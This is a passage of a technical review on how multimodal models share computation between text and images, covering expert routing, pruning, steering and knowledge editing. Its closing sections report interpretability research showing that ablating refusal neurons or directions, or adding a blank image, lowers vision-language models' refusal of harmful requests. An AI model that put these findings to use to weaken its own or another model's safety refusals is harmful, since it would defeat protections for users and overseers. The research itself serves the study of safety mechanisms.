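The balancing matters because image tokens outnumbered text tokens by 18 to 1 in their multimodal prompts. An expert that both modalities used at the same rate would get only 5% of its tokens from text, so a raw count would make it look like an image expert. Tong and colleagues use an equivalent scale from −1 (images only) to +1 (text only). They call an expert that scores above 0.5 a text expert, meaning that text tokens select it at more than three times the rate image tokens do.

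### LIMoE and the effect of balancing

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues at Google trained LIMoE, the first large mixture-of-experts model for both images and text (*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, 2022). LIMoE, which isn't a language model, encodes an image and a caption separately with the same transformer, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. Most versions had 32 experts per layer and sent each token to one of them.

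Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to one expert. Developers therefore add a balancing loss, which penalises uneven use during training. In LIMoE, the usual balancing losses didn't work well. Each expert could process only a fixed number of tokens and skipped the rest, and images supplied 3 to 17 times as many tokens as text. In one setup, the router perfectly balanced the image tokens and dropped every text token, yet one balancing loss was still within 0.5% of its best possible value.

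Mustafa and colleagues added two losses for text. One encourages the router to make a confident choice for each token, and the other to spread text tokens over at least S experts. Some experts came to process mainly text or mainly images, while others processed both. But the number of text experts closely followed S, so the developers largely determined it by choosing S.

This setting made little difference to performance. In 28 training runs with S between 9 and 32, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without further training stayed between 56.1% and 58.3%. The highest setting pushed text to use all 32 experts. However, training was often unstable when S was 2.5 or 4.

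Mustafa and colleagues also removed experts when LIMoE was encoding only one modality, starting with those that modality used least. LIMoE could encode text with four experts per layer without losing much accuracy, but for images, keeping more experts was always better. Encoding text therefore required almost none of the experts that mainly processed images. Few text tokens had gone to those experts in the first place, so this result is not very informative. The experiment also doesn't show whether images benefit from having experts of their own.

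### Routing in current models

Large open models have many experts that images use almost exclusively. The table shows the results of Ge and colleagues for three of them:

| Model | All experts | Text share of 5% or less | Text share of 95% or more | Vision-exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 983 | 89 | 727 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 1,664 | 208 | 9 | 144 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 3,840 | 292 | 521 | 123 |

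An expert is vision-exclusive if the router selects it over ten times as often for image tokens as for text tokens, and more often for image tokens than it would if it used all experts equally. In Qwen3-VL, these experts receive 24.8% of the selections for image tokens and 0.6% of those for text tokens in the same prompts. Most experts lie between the extremes of image and text specialisation, and in Gemma-4 the text experts outnumber the image experts.

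The counts depend on the data. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,840 image patches and the same number of text tokens from seven datasets. In the same Qwen3-VL model, they found only 462 experts with a text share of 5% or less. A second cluster of 433 experts had a text share of 60% to 65%, so experts specialised much less strongly in text than in images.

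Routing also depends on what an image shows. Marsili and colleagues found that images of related classes, such as tabby cats and golden retrievers, shared more experts than images of unrelated classes did. A narrow sample of images could therefore miss some of the experts used for images.

The vision-exclusive experts also respond to some text. Ge and colleagues gave the models ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) as ordinary text. Tokens from the ASCII art reached these experts far more often than tokens from captions of the same things. Shuffling the characters made the pictures unrecognisable but left the routing unchanged, so the experts were responding to unusual strings of characters rather than to the shapes.

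Modality preferences also appear in a smaller model without any instruction to the router. *MoTE* (2025) reports that its routing patterns differ between text and images but stay much the same across tasks. Tong and colleagues showed that these preferences also appear in jointly trained models, which don't start from a text model.

### What happens without the image experts

Ge and colleagues tested whether the models need their vision-exclusive experts by removing them, so that tokens went to the next-best experts. They also turned off all the experts that the router can choose from, either for image tokens or for text tokens. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across five image-understanding tests.

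| Experts removed | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive experts | −1.0 at most | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Random experts, same number | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| All, for image tokens only | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All, for text tokens only | −45 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

Removing vision-exclusive experts did not lower any model's score more than removing random experts did. Each test had only 120 questions, which is too few to reliably detect a drop of a point or two but enough to detect a large one.

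The experts are active. In Qwen3-VL, their outputs are about as large as those of other experts, and they receive slightly more tokens from the part of the picture a question is about than from the background. Ge and colleagues conclude that other experts can do the same work.

The number of image tokens an expert receives is a poor guide to its importance. For each layer of Qwen3-VL, the researchers took the 16 experts that received the most image tokens. Of these 768 experts, 344 were vision-exclusive and 424 also processed text, and the two groups handled about the same number of image tokens. Removing the 344 lowered the score over eight tests by 0.7 points, while removing the 424 lowered it by 31.5. Nearly all of the larger drop came from text tokens. Removing the 424 for text tokens alone lowered the score by 30.0 points, compared with 1.0 point for image tokens alone.

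Text processing was also more fragile when Li and colleagues pruned separate copies of the weights for each modality. But removing feed-forward processing for image tokens can also lower scores. Gemma-4 lost 25.5 points when all its selectable experts were disabled for image tokens, even though it also has an ordinary feed-forward network that stayed active. It represents an image with at most 280 tokens, compared with 1,280 in Qwen3-VL, so it may have less redundancy. All three models got worse at reading text in images. On TextVQA, Kimi-VL lost 17 points and Gemma-4 lost 55, and Qwen3-VL lost 10 to 12 points on each of two tests that involve such reading.

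Ge and colleagues trace many of the vision-exclusive experts to balancing. When one modality supplies most of the tokens, a router can balance the load by sending some of those tokens to experts that the other modality rarely uses. Kimi-VL balances its experts by adding a learned adjustment to the router's scores. Without this adjustment, it had 53 vision-exclusive experts instead of 144 and performed the same. When the researchers continued training on text alone, text tokens began to use the vision-exclusive experts only if balancing forced them to, and this neither improved performance on text nor harmed performance on vision.

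### Scoring experts separately for text and images

An expert's effect on the output is a better measure of importance than its traffic. Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, presents a pruning method called MAEP that scores expert j as follows:

ΔH = average of ‖H − H₋ⱼ‖²

H is the layer's output for one token, and H₋ⱼ is the output without expert j, with the remaining experts' weights increased to compensate. Averaging over text tokens gives a text score, and over image tokens an image score.

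The two scores often rank the experts differently. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.63 in Gemma-4, 0.38 in InternVL3.5-30B-A3B and 0.01 in Qwen3-VL. The low correlation in Qwen3-VL could reflect either strong specialisation or unstable rankings. In InternVL3.5, the image rankings from a dataset of general images and a dataset of charts had a correlation of about 0, while the text rankings from the same datasets had a correlation of about 0.5. Image rankings therefore agreed better with text rankings from the same dataset than with image rankings from the other dataset.

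Kim also found that removing an expert from InternVL3.5 changed the model's predictions up to 29 times more at image tokens than at text tokens. The model doesn't generate anything from its predictions at image tokens, so this difference doesn't mean that image understanding is more fragile.

MAEP avoids the unstable image rankings by using only the 2% of image tokens that receive the least attention from text. These mostly show background, and they gave similar rankings for both datasets. After putting the scores from different layers on a common scale, the method combines them:

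s = (1 − α) × text score − α × low-attention image score

It then removes the experts with the lowest s across the whole model. The minus sign means that a high image score lowers an expert's s, because such an expert processes parts of the picture that the text doesn't use. The value of α ranges from 0.1 for Gemma-4 to 0.8 for InternVL3.5.

Kim compared MAEP with REAP, a method that scores experts on all tokens together. The next table shows the average performance retained on eight multimodal and three text tests.

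| Model | REAP, 25% removed | MAEP, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed | MAEP, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 95.9% | 97.7% | 88.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 94.8% | 96.6% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-4 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 80.9% | 86.7% |

Ignoring modality cost little at 25% and more at 50%, especially in Gemma-4. But the methods also differ in their formulas and in how many experts they remove from each layer, so separating the modalities may not explain the whole gap. Kim tested the separation directly only in InternVL3.5 with 50% of the experts removed:

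| Scores used | MMStar | ChartQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEP | 63.3 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| One score for all tokens | 51.1 | 41.2 | 66.0 |
| Separate text and image scores, using all image tokens | 48.3 | 38.8 | 66.9 |
| Text score alone, same number removed per layer | 60.1 | 56.2 | 76.5 |
| REAP | 63.3 | 65.3 | 74.4 |

Not separating the modalities greatly reduced performance, particularly on reading charts. REAP doesn't separate them either but did much better, so the drop partly reflects a weakness in the ΔH score. Separation alone isn't enough, since separate scores did no better when calculated from all the image tokens. The text score alone preserved most of the performance on these image tests, as text calibration did when Li and colleagues pruned LLaVA-NeXT.

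The content of the calibration data can matter as much as the separation. When Kim replaced 30% of the calibration samples with charts, Qwen3-VL's score on ChartQA at 50% pruning rose from 69.6 to 83.5.

### Giving each modality its own weights

Some architectures assign weights by modality instead of leaving specialisation to a router. In a Mixture-of-Transformers, every layer has separate feed-forward, attention and normalisation weights for each modality, and a token always uses the weights for its own modality. Attention still runs over the whole sequence, so text tokens can use information from image tokens. Each set of weights is trained on its own modality, unlike the copies that Li and colleagues pruned.

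*SMAR* (2025) is an intermediate design. It adds a training loss that controls how far the routing of text and image tokens diverges, without assigning experts to modalities in advance. According to the survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), more sharing reduces the resources needed to add expertise but may limit how much the experts can differ.

Shared and separate weights are difficult to compare fairly. If a model for three modalities is limited to 12 layers of weights in total, one shared network can be 12 layers deep, while three separate networks can have only four layers each. The total size is the same, but every token in the shared network gets three times as much processing, so a comparison at equal size favours sharing. If the separate networks have 12 layers each, the processing per token is equal, but they have three times as many weights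 in total, so this comparison favours separation.

*Depth Over Specialization in Small Multimodal Transformers* compares shared and separate small encoders for text, images and speech, which learn to match inputs that belong together. One deeper shared encoder often found the right match more reliably than separate encoders with the same total number of transformer weights, though some of this advantage could come from depth alone. Merging separate encoders into one also kept performance similar on several pairs of modalities with far fewer weights. When the size of the shared encoder was fixed, adding a third modality improved weaker pairs, such as images and audio, but made stronger pairs worse.

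*A Shared Encoder Approach to Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) compared a shared encoder with separate encoders for matching medical images with text, using about 125 million parameters for each design. The shared encoder had a larger advantage when the training set was smaller. A likely reason is that all its weights learn from both modalities, whereas each separate encoder learns from only one.

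LIMoE compares shared and modality-specific experts at equal size and compute. Mustafa and colleagues trained one version in which any token could use any of the 32 experts, and another with five experts reserved for text and 27 for images. In both versions, each token used one expert.

| Design | ImageNet accuracy | Correct image found for a caption | Correct caption found for an image |
|---|---|---|---|
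| Shared pool of experts | 56.9% | 25.6% | 39.7% |
| Separate pools | 56.8% | 25.1% | 39.1% |

The differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so strict separation had no clear effect on performance. It did make training more stable and removed the need for the extra balancing losses. These results apply only to the experts, because both versions shared their attention weights.

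LIMoE beat dense models by about ten percentage points on ImageNet at the same compute per token, but it also had many more weights. The result with separate pools suggests that the gain came from this extra capacity, not from how the router divided it between modalities. A model can therefore develop clear specialisation that doesn't improve its performance.

### Weight changes from training on one modality

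Researchers can also look for specialisation in what a model learned. *Multi-Modality Expansion and Retention for LLMs through Parameter Merging and Decoupling* does this with a method called MMER. It starts with four models for images, audio, video and point clouds, which are sets of points that describe three-dimensional shapes. All four began as the text model Vicuna-7B, so their weights correspond one to one. The method works like this:

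1. Subtract Vicuna's weights from each model's weights to get its changes, τᵢ.
2. Set the smallest 20% of each model's changes to zero.
3. Merge the four sets of changes into one, τ*, resolving conflicts where some models raised a weight and others lowered it.
4. Put a weight in modality i's mask if τᵢ and τ* have the same sign and |τᵢ| ≥ λᵢ × 0.5 × |τ*|.
5. To process that modality, add the merged changes selected by its mask to Vicuna's weights.

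Suppose the merged change to a weight is +0.004 and λ is 1. The weight would be in the mask of a model that changed it by +0.003, but not in the mask of one that changed it by +0.001 or −0.003. A smaller λ selects more weights, and the researchers tune λ for each modality, so the size of a mask depends partly on their choice.

Keeping the changes separate is useful when combining models that were trained separately. Excluding three classification tests, MMER retained an average of 99.4% of the original accuracy, compared with 88.3% for averaging the models' weights. The changes evidently interfere with one another when averaged. A jointly trained model may not have the same conflicts, because joint training can adjust the weights to suit every modality at once.

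The audio mask contains 2.2% of the weights. Of these, 41.7% are in no other mask, 23.2% are also in the video mask, 21.1% in the image mask and 22.1% in the point-cloud mask. The three overlaps add up to 66.4%, but only 58.3% of the audio weights are in any other mask, so some of the audio weights, at most about 8%, must be in more than one of the other masks.

These percentages don't by themselves show that training on different modalities changes the same weights. If the image mask covered 20% of the model, about 20% of the audio weights would be in it by chance. Also, the masks can overlap only where both changes have the same sign as the merged change, which excludes weights that training on the two modalities changed in opposite directions.

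Only 50.6% of the audio model's changes had the same sign as the merged change, roughly what chance would produce, compared with 69.2% for images and 70.1% for point clouds. But the audio changes were so small that they had little influence on the sign of the merged change.

MMER also tests the effect of the overlapping weights. With the merged changes, the audio model's average accuracy on two sound classification tests rose from 24.7% to 38.5%. Replacing the merged values of the overlapping weights with the audio model's own reduced it to 24.3%. The improvement therefore came from values that the other models had helped to set. The paper suggests that the original audio model had trouble following classification instructions, which the other models' training data included. If so, the shared weights made the audio model better at following written instructions, rather than at recognising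 sounds.

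## What overlap implies about shared computation

Masks, neuron lists, circuits and routing counts show which parts of a model matter for an input, or at least which are active, but not what those parts do. A model can use the same weights to do separate work for text and images, or duplicate the same work in different weights.

### Same weights, separate work

Consider a small matrix with two input channels and two outputs:

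W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

The first output adds the two channels and the second subtracts them. A text token of (1, 1) therefore produces (2, 0), and an image token of (1, −1) produces (0, 2). Every weight has magnitude 1 and every channel has norm 1 for both inputs, so the Wanda scores are the same for text and images. With the same rule for breaking ties, the masks are also identical, with an IoU of 1. Yet the outputs are orthogonal, and later layers could treat them as unrelated.

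The score doesn't capture the difference because it is computed separately for each channel and squares the values, which removes their signs. Counting active neurons gives the opposite result. If each output feeds its own hidden unit, and that unit responds only to positive values, text activates one unit and the image activates the other, so the IoU is 0.

Ablation can also mislead here. Deleting the weight from the second channel to the first output changes the text output to (1, 0) and the image output to (1, 2). Both outputs depend on the weight, but it strengthens a signal for text and cancels one for the image.

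### Different neurons, same work

Suppose two neurons are near-duplicates, with almost the same incoming and outgoing weights, and each list has room for only one of them. The first might rank slightly higher on a text sample and the second on an image sample. The IoU is then 0, although either neuron could replace the other. Removing one neuron at a time may also fail to show that either matters, because the other remains.

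Real models seem to contain backups like this. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 10 vision-language models for neurons that make the model refuse harmful requests. After each search, they held those neurons at a fixed value and searched again. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in three rounds. Across the models, they found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total in the first round.

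*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) suggests that Emu3, another multimodal model, has redundant copies of spatial information in its early and late layers. Interventions in the two places harmed the same tasks to nearly the same degree (a correlation of 0.97). This is weaker evidence of duplication than the repeated searches, because the result would look much the same if the early layers simply passed the information to the late ones.

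### What to test besides overlap

The table shows how the two examples would fare under four tests.

| Test | Same weights, separate work | Near-duplicate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the selected parts | Complete | None |
| Removing one part | Can affect both inputs | Can affect neither |
| Swapping the selected parts | Succeeds, because they are the same parts | Succeeds |
| Making a change with text and testing it with images | The change doesn't carry over | The change carries over |

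Only the last test distinguishes the examples correctly. To see why, suppose we train the small matrix to output (3, 0) instead of (2, 0) for the text token. The smallest such change adds 0.5 to both weights in the first row. The output for the image token is still (0, 2) because the two additions cancel.

One gradient step on a text input x changes a weight matrix by η e xᵀ, where e is the error in the output and η is the step size. This changes the output for an image input y by η e (x · y). If x and y have the same length, the change for y equals the change for x multiplied by their cosine similarity. This is only a rough guide because a full model has many layers, but it explains why transfer requires similar inputs as well as shared weights.

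Two modalities may share some computation even when an edit made for one doesn't transfer to the other. For example, one neuron might respond to the word "heron" and another to pictures of herons, while both add the same vector to the residual stream. Editing the first neuron's outgoing weights would leave the second unchanged, although every later layer that reads the vector could process both cases the same way.

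So no single test is enough. Ablation shows that a model needs the parts removed, provided that removing an equal number of other parts, matched for type, layer and activity, does less damage. Li and colleagues compared each candidate neuron with 300 control neurons, drawn from the candidates' layers in the same proportions. They also replaced activity with its average on harmless requests instead of setting it to zero, a value the rest of the model may rarely receive. Swapping shows that two sets of parts can perform the same function, but it is informative only where the sets differ. Transfer shows whether a change made in one modality has the matching effect in the other.

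### Where text and image vectors lie

The cosine rule makes the similarity of representations important. Shukor and Cord found that text tokens and perceptual tokens each occupy a narrow cone in the residual stream, so vectors of the same kind point in roughly the same direction. The cones for text and perceptual tokens are far apart, and images, video and audio also have separate cones in the single-task models. Perceptual tokens change much less from layer to layer than text tokens do.

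The two kinds of vector are more alike inside the blocks (a cosine of 0.45 in Vicuna), especially just after attention. Shukor and Cord describe them as "steering blocks" that gradually turn the cones towards each other. Each block adds only a small vector to the stream, so the original difference persists.

The higher cosine similarity inside the blocks could come from a component that all inputs share rather than from a match in meaning. Suppose every vector that leaves an attention layer contains a fixed part and a part that depends on the input. If the fixed part makes up 45% of the squared length, two unrelated inputs will have a cosine of 0.45. Comparing photographs with the wrong captions would show how much of the similarity comes from the fixed part.

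Shukor and Cord also found that models and training checkpoints with more similar text and image vectors performed better and mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the picture. This suggests that alignment may contribute to both results, but a connector also improves in other ways as it trains, and the comparison between finished models covers only four versions of LLaVA-1.5.

The separation partly depends on how images enter the model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares a model that receives image tokens in the input sequence with two designs that inject visual information layer by layer. The image tokens gradually moved towards the text tokens, while the injected visual information stayed separate at every depth. These comparisons use only three dimensions of the vectors, so they could miss similarity in the rest.

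Image and text vectors that closely match may still not undergo the same computation. In one model that Krojer and colleagues tested, which paired Qwen2-7B with an image encoder, image tokens at every depth were most similar to text vectors from layer 16. Text reaches that form only after 16 layers, whereas image tokens resemble it from the start. Layer 3, for example, applies the same weights to both, but it receives text in an early form and images in a late one, so those weights may well affect the two differently.

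### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that language models map different kinds of input into a common space in their middle layers, process them there, and convert the result into the required output. In this space, inputs with similar meanings lie close together whether they are English, Chinese, code, images or sounds. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central "hub" in the human brain connects information from different senses.

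Their test uses relative similarity:

sim(image, its caption) > sim(image, another caption)

The hypothesis only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions. A photograph of a heron meets this requirement if its cosine similarity is 0.12 with its own caption and 0.08 with the others. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the separate cones that Shukor and Cord found.

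In both LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, the representations of 1,000 photographs were closer to those of matching captions than to those of mismatched ones. The same was true of 1,000 sound clips and their labels in SALMONN, an audio model. Wu and colleagues also showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and found the word in the output vocabulary nearest to each image token. In the middle layers, the nearest word was the right colour word up to about 20% of the time, far above chance for a vocabulary of thousands of words.

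These results show some alignment, but they don't show that the model uses it. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave Chameleon an image with two colours and replaced the internal vectors for one of them with a vector calculated from colour words. They did this at a chosen layer and all later layers, then asked the model to name both colours. When the replacement started at the best layer, the model named the new colour and still named the unchanged colour correctly in over 80% of 48 cases. The unchanged colour is a useful control, because a general push towards one colour word would probably have affected both answers.

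The experiment shows that Chameleon can use a word's vector at an image position. It is weaker evidence that the model normally represents images this way, because the researchers replaced the image vectors completely. Their result in SALMONN is more informative. They played the model animal sounds, added the difference between two animals' word vectors to its internal state, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. This made the model more likely to give the correct answer for the added animal, "yes" for a mammal and "no" for a non-mammal. To do this, the model had to connect the added animal with a fact about it, not just repeat the word.

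The hypothesis is about vectors rather than weights, but if it is right, text and images should share more computation in the middle layers than in the early ones. The neuron groups in Qwen2.5-Omni fit this prediction. The pruning masks fit it less well, because they also overlap heavily in the first layers.

### Steering images with directions from text

Later researchers tested the idea by steering, which means adding vectors to a model's internal state. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from the original text-only backbones and added them to the multimodal models built on those backbones.

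In a small demonstration, researchers gave PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed to orange and then to red. The direction that meant "red" in the text model therefore still had a related meaning at image positions after multimodal training.

They also tried to improve answers to questions about where objects are in a picture. Their most successful vector was the average internal state for words that express spatial relations minus the average for other words in the same sentences. The table shows accuracy when they added it to different tokens.

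| Model | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement came from steering the text tokens. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't require images and text to share anything, because the vector may just help the model process the question. Steering the image tokens is the relevant test of sharing, and its effects were small. All the scores are multiples of two thirds of a point, which suggests about 150 test questions. If so, the changes from steering the image tokens amount to four more correct answers, one fewer and five more, which could easily be chance.

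*Through the LENS* (2026) steered image and text tokens at layer 8 of LLaVA towards concepts that appeared mainly in text or mainly in images. Each score combines two ratings from 0 to 2, one for fluency and one for how well the output matched the concept. Steering image tokens towards a text concept scored 1.24, close to the score for steering them towards an image concept. Steering text tokens towards an image concept scored 0.92. But the prompts also named the concept, so the model could have mentioned it without any steering.

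Steering can also produce an answer that has nothing to do with the input. When Lin and colleagues steered the neurons that audio and text shared for "happy", Qwen2.5-Omni described every silent recording as happy, compared with 20% without steering and 45% with the most effective random set of neurons. The shared neurons clearly influence the answer, but a silent recording contains no emotion to detect. Removing the shared neurons gave better evidence that the model relies on them. It was about as damaging as removing the same number of the neurons most specific to audio.

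Lin and colleagues also objected that the evidence for the semantic hub in audio came from one model, used non-speech sounds and relied on comparisons of whole vectors. In their own data, such comparisons mostly did not reveal the match. If a hub exists for audio, it probably occupies few dimensions.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses a stricter measure of steering. It adds a vector for one emotion to the image tokens while the model processes an image of a face, then measures the change in probability for that emotion and for five others. Adding the vector should make its emotion more probable and the other five less probable, which would be unlikely if the vector only disrupted the model. Subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect.

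Multimodal training may also affect how a model reasons about text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports an experiment on a direction in the residual stream that relates vision to language. The direction had a causal effect in nine of the ten configurations tested. In those nine, interfering with it harmed written tasks that involve spatial imagery more than those that involve manipulating symbols. No image was present, so the text tasks seem to depend on something related to vision. Another possible explanation is that spatial tasks are more fragile in general. A second intervention that harmed only the symbolic tasks would help rule this out.

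### Editing a fact in one modality

Knowledge editing offers a direct transfer test. Researchers change a few weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question, then ask the question in another form. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* does this for text and images. The same question can appear in three forms:

- **Text only:** "What is the country of origin of the Angora rabbit?"
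- **Image without the name:** a photograph, with a question about "the rabbit in the photo".
- **Image with the name:** a photograph, with a question that names the Angora rabbit.

For each form of the prompt, the study ranks the backbone's neurons by their direct contribution to the answer at the last token. In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the top neurons for text alone and those for the image without the name was 0.018 for the top 50 and 0.022 for the top 1,000. In Qwen-VL, it was about 0.3. The study concludes that models store the same fact in separate pathways for text and images.

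#### How small the overlap is

The study doesn't define its overlap measure. If it is intersection over union (IoU), the reported figures are much higher than chance. InstructBLIP's backbone has 352,256 neurons (32 layers of 11,008), so two random sets of 1,000 would share about three neurons and have an IoU of 0.0014. The reported 0.022 is about 15 times that and corresponds to about 43 shared neurons. For the top 50, an IoU of 0.018 is about 250 times the chance level but corresponds to only about two shared neurons.

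If the figures instead give the share of each list that also appears in the other, 0.022 means 22 shared neurons, about eight times as many as chance would produce. Either way, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, but over 95% of each does not appear in the other.

A low overlap may have little to do with where the fact is stored. In InstructBLIP, the neurons for the two questions asked with an image had an overlap of about 0.93, even though only one question named the rabbit. If naming the rabbit gave access to a separate text pathway, we might expect the model to use some of that pathway's neurons for the question that named it. The presence of an image seems to matter much more than how the model identifies the rabbit. Adding a blank image to the text-only question would show whether any image has this effect.

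Some of the top neurons also have no obvious connection with the fact. For the question about the rabbit's country of origin, InstructBLIP's top text neuron promotes the names of countries, but its top image neuron promotes words about golf. When the right answer is "New World warbler", the top text neuron promotes words such as "war", "Ward" and "Walker", apparently responding to the first letters of "warbler". In these cases, the ranking didn't find where the model stores the fact.

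#### Whether edits carry over

The next table shows how often an edit made with an image and text produced the new answer on questions with an image and on text-only questions.

| Model | Fine-tuning | FiNE | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 99.4% → 98.2% | 86.5% → 68.3% | 99.6% → 28.1% |
| LLaVA | 100.0% → 99.7% | 97.0% → 92.7% | 99.6% → 26.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 98.8% → 98.2% | 92.3% → 79.8% | 99.8% → 27.8% |

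SERAC had by far the largest drop, but it stores the new fact in an external memory instead of editing the model's neurons, and uses a classifier to detect when a question requires that fact. The drop shows that the classifier often fails to detect this for the text-only question, so the result isn't evidence about how the model stores facts.

Fine-tuning carried over almost perfectly, but it also changed the answers to unrelated questions. On a scale where 100 means no change, the similarity of these answers to the originals fell to between 1 and 32. Such a broad change could affect text and images even if they used separate neurons.

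FiNE is the most relevant of the three because it edits selected neurons. Its edits often failed on text alone in InstructBLIP but usually transferred in LLaVA. The study describes the neuron overlap in LLaVA as very low, so low overlap doesn't reliably predict that an edit will fail to transfer. Qwen-VL had a much higher overlap than LLaVA and a larger drop.

DECODE, the study's own method, edits the text neurons using text questions and the image neurons using image questions. With both edits, the new answer appeared in at least 91% of cases for every model and form of question. More revealing are the results after only one of the two edits:

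| Model | Neurons and questions used for the edit | New answer on text alone | New answer with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Image | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA | Text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA | Image | 63.9% | 88.5% |

In InstructBLIP, editing 20 image neurons changed the answer to the text-only question 86.7% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the fact being stored separately for images and text. The figure is less certain because editing the text neurons first and then the image neurons gave almost exactly the same scores as editing the image neurons alone. If the figure is right, some of the edited neurons must be active enough on text to affect the answer, even if they are not on the text-only list.

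Edits to LLaVA transferred much more weakly from text to images than from images to text. Questions with an image also contain text, so an edit learned from them has more chance to affect text processing. This could explain the asymmetry without separate stores of knowledge for text and images. The edits to one set of neurons also changed many unrelated answers, so some of the transfer could come from general disruption.

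Editing with both kinds of question still helps in practice, but the evidence that the model stores two separate copies of the fact is weak.

### Refusal of harmful images

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from text, so their responses to harmful images are another test of transfer. Li and colleagues searched for refusal neurons using harmful text, then repeated the search using harmful photographs paired with a neutral request to list the steps in the activity shown. They counted both individual outputs of attention layers and parts of the feed-forward network as neurons.

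The text search found 48 to 130 neurons in each of the 10 models, and the image search found zero to nine. The IoU between the two lists therefore can't be above 0.12 in any model. Refusal of text and refusal of images would look almost entirely separate if judged by overlap alone.

Ablation, by contrast, suggests that the text neurons also contribute to refusing harmful photographs. Removing them made nine of the ten models refuse such photographs less often, by 9 to 33 percentage points. The tenth, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, had refused only 10% of them to begin with. In Gemma-4-31B, the image search found no neurons, but removing 123 text neurons lowered refusal of harmful photographs by 26 points. The search tests neurons one at a time, so it can miss a group whose members each have a small effect. The models still wrote normally without the text neurons, and their perplexity on ordinary instructions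 rose by at most 7.4%, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals.

Text and images may share mainly the last step. The neurons were identified from measurements at the final token of the prompt, and in some models removing them mostly eliminated stock phrases such as "I cannot". The model could recognise harm in text and images in different ways and still use the same neurons to start a refusal. This would fit the circuit studies, in which text and images shared more components where the model produces its answer than where it processes the data.

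The few image neurons were specific to the photographs used to find them. Removing a single neuron from Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced refusal by 40 points on similar photographs but had no effect on a different set. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal of images is spread over at least 50 directions in the model's internal space, compared with about five for text. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing one image direction lowered refusal by 30 points and removing 50 lowered it by 53. But removing one random direction also lowered it by 5 points, and removing 50 random directions lowered it by 25. Subtracting these effects leaves 25 points for one image direction and 28 points for 50, so much of the effect specific to image directions may lie in very few of them.

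#### How an image changes the decision

Li and colleagues also conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) disputes this. Adding a blank image made some models refuse more and others less. When refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests both changed clearly, they changed in the same direction. The image therefore changed how readily the model refuses, not only how well it recognises harm. A photograph had the same kind of effect, but adding text of the same length mostly did not.

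The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues used requests that models nearly always refuse as text, which leaves little room for a shift in refusal. Harmless requests make such a shift easier to detect. Even with harmful requests, a blank image raised refusal from 85.6% to 95.6% in Qwen3-VL-2B and lowered it from 90.7% to 85.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The effect also appeared when the image came after the request. In that order, the request's tokens can't attend to the image, so their internal vectors were unchanged. The image must have had its effect later, in the computation that determined whether the model answered. Preventing later tokens from attending to the image removed some or all of the shift in most of the models tested. A mechanism learned from text can therefore remain in use while an image changes how easily it is triggered.

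Comparisons of directions in models' internal states also suggest that text and images partly share computation. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the direction that separates refused from accepted text requests with the change that an image causes in the model's internal state. Their cosine similarity was positive in all 15 settings and averaged 0.35. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so chance does not explain the similarity. But at a cosine of 0.35, only about 12% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

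*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) used refusal directions derived from text to steer models while they processed images. In most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe inputs more often than safe ones, even though the directions weren't calibrated on image data. The effect of the directions therefore depends on some information about harm in the images. The directions don't isolate that information, because stronger steering also made Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more of the safe inputs.
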